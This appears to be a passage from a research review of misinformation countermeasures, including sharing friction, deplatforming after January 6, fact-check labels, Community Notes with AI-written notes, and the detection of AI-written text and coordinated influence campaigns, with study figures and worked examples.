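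On 20 October 2020, two weeks before the US presidential election, Twitter added friction to sharing for all its users by encouraging anyone who pressed the retweet button to add a comment. Ershov and Morales (2024), in *Sharing News Left and Right*, analysed more than 160,000 tweets by American news outlets and found that the change significantly reduced news sharing. Sharing fell significantly more for left-wing outlets than for right-wing ones.

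If right-wing users were more likely to ignore the prompt, that would explain the difference. They may have been less willing to take advice from Twitter, or may have felt more strongly about the news they were sharing so close to an election. But the change applied to everyone at once, so researchers could not compare users who saw the prompt with similar users who did not. The case also illustrates a risk of friction. If careful people respond most, a measure can reduce total sharing while increasing the proportion that comes from careless or determined users.

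Forwarding limits, such as WhatsApp's cap on how many chats a user can forward a message to at once, don't require anyone to stop and think. Suppose each recipient of a rumour has a 10% chance of forwarding it, and those who do so send it to 20 people. Each recipient then leads to two more on average, and the rumour keeps growing. With a limit of five, each recipient leads to an average of 0.5 more, and the rumour dies out after reaching about twice as many people as first received it.

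Limiting how widely users can forward a message works whether they are inattentive, confused or malicious, and even where encryption prevents the platform from reading messages. But it slows an accurate flood warning just as much as a rumour, and a determined user can forward the message several times or send it to large groups.

### Twitter's removals after 6 January 2021

On 6 January 2021, supporters of Donald Trump attacked the US Capitol. Over the following days, Twitter suspended Trump's account and about 70,000 others, many of them linked to the QAnon conspiracy theory. *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter* (McCabe, Ferrari and colleagues, 2024) studied the effects on a panel of American users matched to voter records.

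According to the Scimex press release *Mass Twitter bans after January 6 riots reduced misinformation*, Twitter removed 1,361 of the 599,686 people in the panel. Those removed had shared 24% of the panel's misinformation. If nobody had replaced them, removing them would have cut the total by that much, far more than the accuracy prompts did even among recent sharers.

Twitter could probably have removed even more misinformation by concentrating on supersharers. Van der Merwe (2021) reported in *As Parler returns, Twitter is still allowing mainstream Republicans to spread misinformation* that almost all of the most prolific spreaders of false claims about election fraud belonged to the Republican mainstream, and that Twitter had largely not acted against them.

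McCabe and colleagues also studied how the removals affected people who stayed. They compared the trend in misinformation before 6 January with the trend after 12 January. They then compared users who had followed at least one of the suspended accounts with users who had followed none. Misinformation fell among both the suspended users and their followers. Oremus (2024) reported in the Washington Post that the findings hold even without Trump's account.

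The followers may have shared less because they had less to retweet, without any change in their attention or motives. If so, removing heavy sharers prevents some sharing by their followers as well as their own.

The attack is another possible cause, since it happened only two days before the removals began. Some users may have felt ashamed of what they had shared, or lost interest in claims about a stolen election once Congress had confirmed the result. Comparing the two groups doesn't rule out this explanation, because people who followed the suspended accounts were probably the most invested in those claims, and the attack could have affected them more than other users even if Twitter had suspended nobody. McCabe and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore can't determine the size of the removals' effect.

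Users typically did not change how much other news they shared, whether it leaned liberal or conservative. This makes a general loss of interest in posting news less likely, but shame or disappointment about election claims in particular could produce the same result.

Many people who spread misinformation also left Twitter without being suspended. The university press release *Study shows banning false information traffickers online can improve public discourse* (2024) reports that the number of supersharers in the panel, about 600 before the attack, fell by more than half. The number of people sharing QAnon content fell from about 650 to 200 within two weeks. Someone who retweets carelessly has little reason to leave a site because it has banned other people. The departures suggest many of these users were committed to a political community, which fits the preference account better than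 the inattention account. But they may also have believed what they shared.

### After the removals

People who leave one platform can post on another. The researcher Manoel Ribeiro told Miller and Hendrix (2024), in *Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection at the US Capitol*, that banned users consistently move to sites such as Telegram and Gab, so an increase in misinformation there may offset the reduction on Twitter. The same number of posts would probably reach fewer people on a smaller site, but those people might become more extreme. *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users* notes that, partly for this reason, researchers have not agreed on whether suspensions work.

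The effects on Twitter itself also seem to have weakened. *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* followed a community of accounts belonging to right-wing American leaders, including Trump. After the removals, the odds that vaccine content came from this community were 0.14 times what earlier trends predicted. In a later period they were 0.36 times the prediction, still a large reduction. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, he reinstated many banned accounts, including Trump's.

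Suspensions may not need to be permanent. Tech Policy Press' *Deplatforming reduces overall attention to online figures* describes a study of 101 influencers in which temporary and permanent bans reduced public attention by similar amounts. The effect was about 60% smaller for the most prominent third of the influencers.

*Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) describes a field experiment during the 2020 US election in which researchers cut exposure to untrustworthy sources in participants' feeds by about 70% for several months. This had no measurable effect on participants' attitudes. The average user already saw little content from these sources, so there was little to remove. Any benefit may be concentrated among the few people who see a lot of it, and an average across all participants could easily miss an effect on them.

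## Checking the claims themselves: fact-check labels, crowd notes and classifiers, 2016 to 2026

Claim checking acts on the false post itself, usually by adding a warning, whereas reminders, friction and suspensions act on users. The largest platforms already check claims, so looking for AI-written text or for users likely to spread false content is worthwhile only if it catches something that claim checking misses, or catches it sooner.

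### How fact-checkers and volunteers judge a post

After the 2016 US election, Facebook began labelling stories "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" if outside organisations had found them false. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, still works with such organisations in the European Union. According to Meta's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* report for the second half of 2025, these organisations must be certified by one of two professional networks. They can rate content false, altered, partly false or missing context. Meta bans advertisements containing content with any of these ratings.

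In January 2021, Twitter (now X) began testing a crowd system that it now calls Community Notes. Volunteers write short notes about posts they think are misleading, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful.

Because X shows only notes that win support from people who usually disagree, an algorithm estimates each rater's viewpoint from their past ratings. In its basic form, it predicts a rating as

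rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

and looks for the values that best fit all the ratings. As Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, explain, a rater's estimated viewpoint closely matches their politics. Support that comes mainly from one side counts towards a note's slant and not its helpfulness.

Suppose 90 left-leaning and 10 right-leaning people rate a note, and 90% of the left but only 10% of the right find it helpful. Although 82 of the 100 raters find the note helpful, the algorithm would estimate only about a 50% chance that someone halfway between the two groups would. The note would therefore score much lower than one that 82% of each group found helpful.

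The algorithm also lowers the scores of notes with few ratings. In practice, a note needs about 10 ratings before X can show it, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the team that runs the system.

The rule guards against partisan volunteers. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) cites earlier research in which contributors were more likely to write negative notes on the other party's posts and to rate the other party's notes as unhelpful. But the rule can also block an accurate note if one side rejects it.

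### Notes and verdicts from language models

Since September 2025, X has let outsiders run AI programs that write notes, though human volunteers still decide which notes appear. The Community Notes team runs the largest of these programs, the Community Writer. It collects posts that users have questioned, and a classifier predicts which could earn a helpful note. Two versions of the language model Grok then search the web and X and draft notes. Other models reject drafts that have weak sources or resemble earlier notes that failed. After submitting a note, the program checks the note's ratings every minute and deletes the note if it seems likely to fail.

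In June 2026, the Community Writer produced 52% of the notes that X showed. By September, X was showing 86% more notes a day than before it had AI writers. Miller and colleagues were assessing their own product, but Li and Bakker ran an independent test with their own AI writer. Over three months, their writer published 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 notes that people had written on the same posts.

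X showed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones. But X gave AI writers access to a post only after enough users had flagged it, so the AI notes usually came later and received fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes had slightly higher helpfulness scores (0.21 compared with 0.18). Left-leaning and neutral raters scored AI notes about 10 points higher than human notes on a 100-point scale, while right-leaning raters scored them about 1 point higher.

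Software can also check claims without volunteers. A typical program finds relevant documents and asks a language model whether they support the claim. *GauntletScore* (2026) distinguishes between small models trained on artificial examples of supported and unsupported claims and general models that answer any yes-or-no question with a probability. Both can assess whether a document supports a claim, but someone still has to find an accurate document.

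Checking a claim is hardest when the rumour is new. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) found that models can settle many claims from memory, but their accuracy depends on how they receive additional evidence. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), chatbots answered 88% of questions about emerging news correctly, with the best reaching about 95%.

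Where false posts are rare, even a program with 95% accuracy would get most of its flags wrong if it labelled posts by itself. X avoids this problem by using AI to propose notes and leaving the decision to people.

### What warning labels do in experiments

In *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, Martel and Rand (2024) pooled 21 experiments with 14,133 Americans. Participants saw true and false headlines, and a randomly chosen group saw warnings on most of the false ones. In 10 experiments participants rated how accurate the headlines were, and in the other 11 they said whether they would share them.

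The warnings reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.7%. Among people who trusted fact-checkers least, the reductions were 12.9% and 16.7%. Accuracy prompts reduced willingness to share false headlines by about 10% in the pooled surveys. Warning labels probably have a larger effect because they mark which headlines are false, while people who see an accuracy prompt still have to work that out.

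Who issues the label may also matter. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) cites an experiment in which labels from fact-checkers deterred sharing more than labels from news media, the public or AI, but describes the overall evidence as mixed. Explanations seem to increase trust in fact-checks. In *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, participants rated their trust in different fact-checks, and the ratings were converted to a scale from 0 to 1. A plain flag from experts scored 0.59, a plain flag from the community 0.57, and a community note that gave reasons 0.63. Trump supporters gave the notes 0.58 and Biden supporters 0.68.

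### Reposts after a note appears

Researchers can't easily choose at random which posts get notes on a real platform, so Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tracked 40,078 posts from March to June 2023 for which somebody had proposed a note. X showed a note on 6,757 of them. They compared each of these with an artificial post, made by combining several posts without a visible note, whose views, likes and reposts matched the noted post's up to the moment the note appeared.

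Over the next 48 hours, posts with notes gained 46.1% fewer reposts than their comparison posts but only 13.5% fewer views, so the notes mainly affected what people did after seeing the post. In X's own earlier randomised test, notes made users 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost misinformation.

The posts without visible notes may have been less clearly false, or more divisive, than those with them. But the results were similar when Slaughter and colleagues limited the comparison group to posts whose proposed notes had scored well.

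The effect on a post's total reposts was much smaller, at 11.6%, because about three-quarters of them had already happened. The next table shows how much the delay mattered.

| Time between post and note | Change in reposts after the note | Change in total reposts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 hours | −49.6% | −24.9% |
| 12 to 23 hours | −44.1% | −12.3% |
| 23 to 47 hours | −38.8% | −4.3% |
| More than 47 hours | −6.2% | −0.1% |

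Notes that took more than 47 hours also seem to have drawn attention to old posts, which gained 13.6% more views than expected.

Delay may also explain why findings on crowd notes conflict. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) cites one team that first estimated that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 61%, and later found no effect on engagement with misinformation. Both results could be right if notes work well once they appear but usually appear too late to change total engagement.

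AI note writers should help reduce the delay, but many posts are already hours old when X sends them to these writers. In June 2026, half of the posts in the smallest feed, which contains those with the most requests for notes, were more than 10 hours old. In the largest feed, the median age was about three hours, and a tenth of the posts arrived within nine minutes. Volunteers still have to rate the notes once they are written.

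Receiving a note seems to change a user's later posting very little. Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, followed 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after a correction. They compared users whose posts received a visible note with similar users whose posts had proposed notes that stayed hidden. A first correction changed the number of original posts by −0.1%, with an interval from −2.7% to 2.6%.

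The quarter of accounts that had been posting the most misleading content then posted 10.2% more than expected. The evidence that they also posted more misleading content was weaker. Notes can therefore limit the damage from a heavy sharer's individual posts, but the account keeps posting, and each new misleading post needs its own note.

### Most false posts never get a label

Community Notes is usually accurate, but it misses many posts that professional fact-checkers cover. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which 97% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked up posts that the news agency AFP's US bureau had fact-checked since April 2025, and found notes on only 20.5% of those on X and 3.0% of those on Instagram.

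Suppose notes appear on 20.5% of false posts and cut those posts' total reposts by 11.6%, as in 2023. If posts with notes are about as popular as the others, the system would prevent only 2.4% of all reposts of false content. Accuracy prompts had similarly small effects in the Facebook and Twitter trials. Notes now arrive faster, and they may appear on more popular posts, so the real figure could be higher.

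Labelling only some falsehoods can also make the rest look more believable. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, showed 5,271 people 12 true and 12 false headlines. One group saw "disputed" tags on half the false headlines, and the other saw no tags. The tags made people believe the tagged headlines less and the untagged ones more. The increase was almost a third as large as the reduction.

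This is a reasonable inference for people to make. Suppose a reader thinks a headline has a probability p of being true, and that fact-checkers examine a fraction c of all headlines and tag every false one they examine. If the headline has no tag, the probability that it is true becomes

p ÷ [p + (1 − p)(1 − c)].

Suppose a reader thinks a headline has a 50% chance of being true, then sees that it has no warning label. If they think fact-checkers examine half of all headlines, they should raise their estimate to 67%. If they think fact-checkers examine only 3%, they should raise it to 51%.

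If belief in each untagged falsehood rises by a third as much as belief in each tagged one falls, tags reduce belief in falsehoods overall only when they cover more than a quarter of them. Community Notes covers less than that on both X and Instagram, at least among the claims AFP checks. But users who know that notes are rare should infer little from a missing one, so the increase in belief in untagged falsehoods is probably smaller on real platforms than in the experiment. Slaughter and colleagues could not test for this increase.

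In a second experiment, with 1,568 people, tagging some true headlines as true eliminated the problem, because a missing tag then meant only that nobody had checked the headline. This would require fact-checkers to spend time on accurate stories. Fact-checks can also have the opposite side effect of making people more suspicious of true information, as *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* reports from experiments in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong.

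### Misleading stories that are not false

Some of the most harmful content contains nothing a fact-checker could call false. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes a study by Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand of the vaccine stories Americans saw on Facebook. The researchers used experiments to estimate how much each of 13,206 links would discourage vaccination, then accounted for how many people had seen it.

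Stories that fact-checkers had flagged did more harm per view, but far fewer people saw them. According to CIDRAP's *Study: Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance much more than outright lies did*, the flagged stories lowered the intention to get vaccinated by 0.05 percentage points per user. Unflagged stories that made vaccines look harmful, such as the Chicago Tribune's report about a doctor's death, lowered it by 2.28 points, or 46 times as much.

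On these estimates, flagged stories caused only about 2% of the total effect. Fact-checking may be part of the reason, since Facebook showed flagged posts to fewer people. Even so, perfect labels on every false story would not have solved most of the problem. A "missing context" rating or a written note suits stories with accurate but misleading headlines better than the word "false", but somebody still has to notice that they mislead. Labelling them also intrudes more on ordinary journalism.

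### Where the platforms stand in 2026

Meta announced in January 2025 that it would replace professional fact-checking in the United States with Community Notes. By September 2026 it reported 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 notes. Mündges (2026) points out in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* that this is only 0.036 published notes per contributor. Meta told Mantzarlis that it now labels twice as many posts a day as under the old programme. This is compatible with the low coverage of AFP's fact-checks if volunteers choose different posts from professionals.

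The November 2026 midterms were the first nationwide US vote since the change. *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks* (Mantzarlis, 2026) draws on 6,519 notes from the month before the vote. About a quarter concerned US politics, and many of the notes gave opinions or unnecessary context instead of checking a fact. But volunteers could correct politicians, whose posts Meta had not allowed its fact-checkers to flag.

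In September 2026, Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. Loupia's *Meta teste les Community Notes en Amérique latine* (2026) reports that the public can't yet see the notes and that professional fact-checking continues during the test. Meta has suggested that the fact-checking could end, according to Bell's *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* (2026). The company's oversight board wants it to keep both, The Straits Times reports in *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026).

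Meta has a stronger reason to keep fact-checkers in the European Union than elsewhere, because since July 2025 the European Commission has used the disinformation code Meta signed as a benchmark for whether the largest platforms comply with the Digital Services Act. TikTok and YouTube are also testing crowd notes.

### Do people reject labels on stories they like?

On the confusion account, a label should reduce sharing because it tells people something they didn't know. On the inattention account, it should also reduce sharing by reminding people to think about accuracy when they are deciding whether to share. On the preference account, a label should have less effect, because someone who already knows a story is false learns nothing from it, though it might make sharing more embarrassing. If motivated reasoning is strong, people should dismiss labels on stories that favour their own side.

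The last prediction has found little support. In Pennycook and colleagues' first experiment, warnings reduced belief more for concordant headlines than for discordant ones, and the researchers argue that this challenges theories of motivated reasoning. However, people believe more concordant falsehoods to begin with, so warnings have more belief to reduce. If warnings cut belief from 20% to 16% for concordant headlines and from 10% to 8% for discordant ones, the first fall is twice as large in percentage points, but both are falls of one fifth. The result is good evidence against a backfire, but some partisans may still have resisted the warnings.

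Notes on X also reduced reposts more for right-leaning posts (55%) than for left-leaning ones (42%), although Republicans tend to rate notes as less helpful. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because X shows only notes that raters on both sides accept, which excludes those that partisans would have rejected.

Distrust of fact-checkers is better evidence that politics matters. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work—Even With Those Who Distrust Fact-Checkers* (2024) reports that the gap between Republicans' and Democrats' trust in fact-checkers was wider among people with more news knowledge and stronger analytic thinking. Kahan's theory predicts this pattern, but well-informed Republicans may also have heard more criticism of fact-checkers and so hold different prior beliefs.

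Labels do not seem to work mainly as reminders. If they did, people should also have become less willing to share unlabelled false headlines, but in Pennycook and colleagues' second experiment they became more willing. The labels may still have had some effect as reminders, but if so, the implied truth effect outweighed it.

Among people who trusted fact-checkers least, labels reduced sharing slightly more than they reduced belief. Concern for reputation could explain this, since people may avoid posting something with a visible warning even if they think the warning is wrong. But the two figures come from different experiments, and the difference may be due to chance.

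Slaughter and colleagues found another sign of social motives. Notes shortened chains of reposts more than the overall fall in reposts would explain, which suggests that the notes had less influence on people who got the post directly from its author. Those people may feel loyal to the author, or they may simply share the author's beliefs.

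## Detecting AI-written text and coordinated accounts, 2019 to 2026

Unlike claim checking, detecting AI-written text doesn't require anyone to decide what is true, and platforms could do it for every post within seconds. But it helps against disinformation only if software can recognise AI-written posts and those posts contain a useful share of the falsehoods.

### From copied text to fresh text

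In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt with several fairly coherent paragraphs. The company held back the largest version until November because it feared misuse, including the mass production of deceptive text. It released that version with a detector trained on GPT-2's output.

In *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) considered how better language models would affect influence operations, which are covert or deceptive efforts to sway a target audience. Investigators had often found these operations by noticing that many accounts posted the same text. A language model can write a different version for every account, which removes that clue. Goldstein and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI, doubted that a social media company could tell whether a campaign used a language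 model unless the model's developer helped to trace the text.

### Three ways to recognise machine-written text

A language model writes by estimating how likely each possible next word is and usually choosing one of the likelier ones. Its text therefore tends to be more predictable than a person's. Statistical detectors use a second language model to measure this. If that model gives the first word of a post a probability of p₁, the second p₂ and so on, the average surprise per word is

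−(log₂ p₁ + log₂ p₂ + … + log₂ pₙ) ÷ n

Some detectors use a language model to estimate how predictable each word in a text is. A word with a probability of 1/2 has 1 bit of surprise, and a word with a probability of 1/16 has 4. A low average across the text suggests that a machine wrote it. Some detectors adjust for subjects that are unpredictable whoever writes about them. Another detector, GECScore, measures how much a language model would correct the text's grammar, since people make more grammatical mistakes than machines do.

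Short posts are hard to classify because they contain few words to average. Suppose human posts average 3.5 bits per word and AI posts 3.0, and the surprise of individual words varies with a standard deviation of 3 bits. Over 20 words, the average will typically be off by 3 ÷ √20, or about 0.67 bits, which is more than the 0.5-bit gap between human and AI text. Over 500 words, it will typically be off by only about 0.13 bits.

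Researchers train classifiers on many texts labelled as human or AI, and the classifiers learn which features separate the two. They are usually more accurate than statistical detectors on text like their training data, but they may learn the quirks of particular models, subjects or websites and then fail on other text.

Watermarks require the AI company's cooperation. In a design that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, each word determines a random division of the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and the model leans towards green ones when it chooses the next word. Readers notice nothing, but anyone who knows the rule can count the green words. If half the vocabulary is green, ordinary text should be about half green, and a detector can calculate how far a text with T words and G green ones departs from that:

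z = (G − 0.5T) ÷ √(0.25T)

A 25-word post with 18 green words has a z-score of 2.2. About 2% of human-written posts of that length would have at least that many by chance, so a platform using this threshold would wrongly flag about 20,000 of every million. A 200-word post with the same proportion of green words has a z-score of 6.2, which would happen by chance less than once in a billion posts. A watermark identifies only text from models whose developers use one, so its absence doesn't mean that a person wrote the post.

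People who want to hide a text's origin can often weaken all three kinds of signal by changing the text.

### Accuracy on single posts

In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) built a difficult test for detectors. They collected 73,521 real messages in 17 languages from Reddit and Telegram, and had two language models imitate each user by writing a reply at the same point in the discussion. They also tested the detectors on posts from real Twitter bots that had revealed in their messages that they were AI.

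The next table shows each detector's AUC, which is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen AI message a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. The last column shows how well the average score of an account's messages identifies whether the account is a bot.

| Detector | Imitated users, single messages | Real bots, single messages | Real bots, whole accounts |
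|---|---|---|---|
| FastDetectGPT (statistical) | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| GECScore (grammar) | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| OSM-Det (trained on other data) | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| Classifier trained on MultiSocial, a 2025 dataset | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Classifier trained on imitated users | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

The trained classifiers do much worse on unfamiliar data. OSM-Det scored 0.999 on text like its training data but 0.62 on single posts from the real bots. *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024) used OSM-Det to track AI text in about 2.4 million posts on Medium, Quora and Reddit. Estimates like these may therefore be unreliable for short posts.

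If the scores of human and AI posts follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.72 would catch only about 7% of AI posts when set to flag 1% of human ones, while a detector with an AUC of 0.97 would catch about 63%. Trokhymovych and colleagues warn that current bots may be harder to detect than the ones they tested, which were older and had revealed themselves to be bots.

The best classifier did better on longer messages. Its AUC on imitated users was 0.92 for messages of up to 50 characters and 0.99 for those over 150. Text from the larger of the two language models was harder to detect.

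Commercial detectors also struggle with short text. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) notes that one of them, Pangram, works best on complete sentences totalling more than 100 words, and uses it to compare groups of campaigns rather than to judge individual documents. *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* (2024) reports that a detector designed for posts on X had a precision of 87% to 97% in validation. Its precision would be lower on a feed with a smaller proportion of AI text than the validation set.

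Companies that sell detectors report a great deal of AI text on social media. *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn* (Spero, 2026) reports that Pangram flagged one in four long posts that users of its browser extension scanned, but flagged replies less often. *Scrolling through ghosts* (Cui, 2026) reports that GPTZero, another detector company, flagged over 18% of 43 million scanned posts and 42% of those on LinkedIn. Chen and colleagues estimated that AI wrote only 1.4% of election posts on X in 2024. The companies' samples depend on who installs their software and what those people read, and some flags will be wrong, so the true proportion across social media could be quite different.

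### Can people tell?

People are not much better than chance at spotting AI text. SMC España's *Las personas apenas distinguen los mensajes políticos generados por IA* (2026) describes a study in the journal PNAS in which 1,122 people compared real posts about the 2024 US presidential debate with AI-generated ones. They identified the AI posts in 58.6% of comparisons. They did best with posts from TikTok and worst with posts from X, and tended to assume that negative posts came from people and positive ones from AI.

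The computer scientist Daniel Gayo Avello told SMC España that the researchers could not be sure that people wrote the "human" posts. If AI wrote some of them, participants may have deserved higher scores. He also questioned why synthetic text should threaten democracy if human text doesn't.

In *Interrupting the Chain*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) asked 504 people to judge who wrote a news text and whether it was true. Participants recognised 58.4% of AI-written texts and 68.1% of fake texts. The next table shows how their accuracy varied with speed and fatigue.

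| Judgements | Correct about the author | Correct about truth |
|---|---|---|
| Made within 34 seconds | 47.8% | 67.3% |
| Made more slowly | 56.4% | 74.1% |
| On the first 10 texts | About 56% | 71.2% (fake news) |
| On texts 21 to 30 | About 56% | 60.9% (fake news) |

In every row, people were better at judging truth than authorship. Slower answers were more accurate on both, as they were for truth in Bago and colleagues' experiment. But participants in this study chose their own pace, so the slower ones may simply have been more careful people. Loth and colleagues call the results for speed and fatigue exploratory, because their analysis did not account for each participant making several judgements.

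Participants recognised AI as the author of 58.6% of false AI texts but only 44.6% of true ones. They may have treated implausibility as a sign of AI, in which case their answers about authorship partly reflected whether they believed the text. The texts came from older models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and those from today's models are probably at least as hard to recognise. In *Can Humans Tell?*, a companion study of 1,054 people (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), participants likewise could not reliably distinguish AI-written news from human-written news.

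### How much false content AI makes, and how far it spreads

Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, examined 82,076 misleading posts that received visible Community Notes on X between January 2023 and January 2025. They used a language model to find notes that described the content as AI-generated. By this measure, 6,024 posts, or 7.3%, contained AI-generated content.

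Most of this content was visual. Only 12.6% of the AI-made posts, about 760, had no image, video or animation attached, and some of those linked to media elsewhere. These 760 posts made up 0.9% of all the misleading posts in the study. A perfect detector of AI-written text would therefore have found very few of the falsehoods that Community Notes identified as AI-made.

The true number is probably higher, because volunteers could mention AI only if they recognised it, and people are poor at recognising AI text. An ordinary-looking false post written by a language model could easily receive a note that corrected the claim without mentioning its origin, which would make no difference to a claim checker.

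Drolsbach and colleagues found that misleading posts identified in the notes as AI-made received 16.9% more reposts than other misleading posts, or 15.9% more after adjusting for topic, media type, account size and other factors. The unadjusted difference implies that these posts accounted for only about 8.5% of all reposts of misleading content in the study.

The AI-made posts spread further even though they seemed less convincing. A language model rated 77% of them as having low believability, compared with 62% of the others, and human coders largely agreed with its ratings in a validation test. The AI-made posts were nearly twice as likely to be about entertainment. People may have reposted them because they were funny or striking, but the data cannot show whether anyone believed them.

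Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, published in October 2026, examined 112 examples of AI-made or AI-altered content from January 2025 to March 2026. The British fact-checking charity judged that 94 of them (84%) gave a substantively false or misleading impression, and that 46 (41%) could cause or contribute to specific harms such as violence or financial loss. Because Full Fact selected examples of misinformation, the 84% does not measure how often AI-made content in general is false. Even within this selection, most items had little or no potential to cause those harms.

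### Labels that say "AI-generated"

A platform could label AI-written posts and let readers decide what to make of them. Such a label differs from a fact-check label, which gives people a reason to think the claim is false.

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a public policy, such as whether colleges should be allowed to pay student athletes. They told some participants that AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* that the messages shifted people's views by almost 10 percentage points on average, and that the labels made no detectable difference to this even though most people believed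 them. The labels also had no detectable effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they intended to share it.

Ptaszek and Metzger (2026), in *Equally Credible?*, found that people rated news articles and social media posts about equally credible whether the label named AI or a human author, with a slight preference for human-labelled social media posts. Giving the label little weight is sensible when judging an argument, because an argument's quality doesn't depend on who wrote it. Authorship might matter more for a claimed eyewitness report, since a language model cannot have seen the event.

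Honest uses of AI make the label even less informative. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* finds that US political campaigns increasingly use AI without disclosing it. If a label appears on campaign leaflets, translations and small businesses' advertisements as well as on propaganda, readers have little reason to treat it as a warning.

### A million posts

Suppose a platform checks a million posts, of which 5% are AI-written, and 1% of those AI-written posts belong to influence campaigns. The platform's detector finds 90% of the AI-written posts and wrongly flags 1% of the human-written ones.

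| Type of post | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written, part of an influence campaign | 500 | 450 |
| Other AI-written posts | 49,500 | 44,550 |
| Human-written | 950,000 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 54,500 |

Of the 54,500 posts the program flags, 45,000 are AI-written, which gives it a precision of 83% as an authorship detector. But only 450 of the flagged posts, or 0.8%, belong to influence campaigns, so moderators looking for propaganda would have to read about 121 flagged posts to find one from a campaign.

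A better detector would barely help, because even a perfect one would flag 50,000 AI-written posts, of which only 500, or 1%, would come from a campaign. It would also miss every campaign post that a person wrote.

The detector in this example is better on single posts than those in the table of AUC scores. It would need an AUC of about 0.995 if its scores for human and AI-written posts followed bell curves of equal width. At an AUC of 0.72, its estimated recall would be 7%. It would then correctly flag 3,500 AI-written posts and wrongly flag 9,500 human ones. Its precision would fall to 27%, and it would find 35 of the 500 campaign posts.

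Wider use of AI can raise a detector's precision while making it less useful for finding campaigns. Suppose the proportion of AI-written posts rises to 25% because ordinary users adopt AI, while the number of campaign posts stays at 500. The original detector would then flag 232,500 posts with 97% precision, but only 0.2% of the flagged posts would belong to campaigns.

### Looking at many posts together

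A detector that is unreliable on one post can be much more accurate on a whole account, because random errors tend to cancel out. When Trokhymovych and colleagues averaged the scores of 20 messages per account, the AUC of their best classifier for real bots rose from 0.72 to about 0.97. They still advise against automatic bans, since the classifier can mistake real people for bots. Even a correct result shows only that an account posts AI text, which someone writing in a second language might do every day.

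A detector can find a campaign only by looking for links between accounts. *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026) describes a method that scores individual messages, then combines the scores by user, period and topic. To test it, Grimme inserted GPT-written messages into real streams of posts, and the method recovered clear patterns of small campaigns.

Combining scores helps because it can reveal an unusual number of flags. The detector in the example above flags about 5.5% of all posts, or about 11 of every 200. If it flags 40 of the 200 posts made about a new topic in one hour, chance is a very unlikely explanation, even though nobody knows which flags are right. The cause could be an event that leads many ordinary users to post AI-written summaries, but a campaign becomes more plausible if the same few accounts made most of the flagged posts.

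Grimme then applied the method to posts about the 2024 US presidential election and found increasing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity. This finding is weaker evidence than the controlled test, because nobody has a full list of the real campaigns to check the results against.

### Detecting coordination without detecting AI

Similar behaviour can also reveal coordinated accounts, whoever writes their posts. *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* (2022) studied astroturfing campaigns, which organisers disguise as spontaneous movements, and found remarkably similar patterns across many countries. It suggests that the people running the accounts put little effort into making each one distinctive because they don't personally care about the cause. Language models weaken this argument because they can supply the variety that these workers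 did not.

*TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) tested coordination detectors on fictional AI-written campaigns whose members were known. It added these to real messages from up to 195 public Telegram channels that covered the wars involving Israel, Gaza and Iran. Detectors that looked for identical text, shared links or simultaneous posting each found only the campaigns that left that trace.

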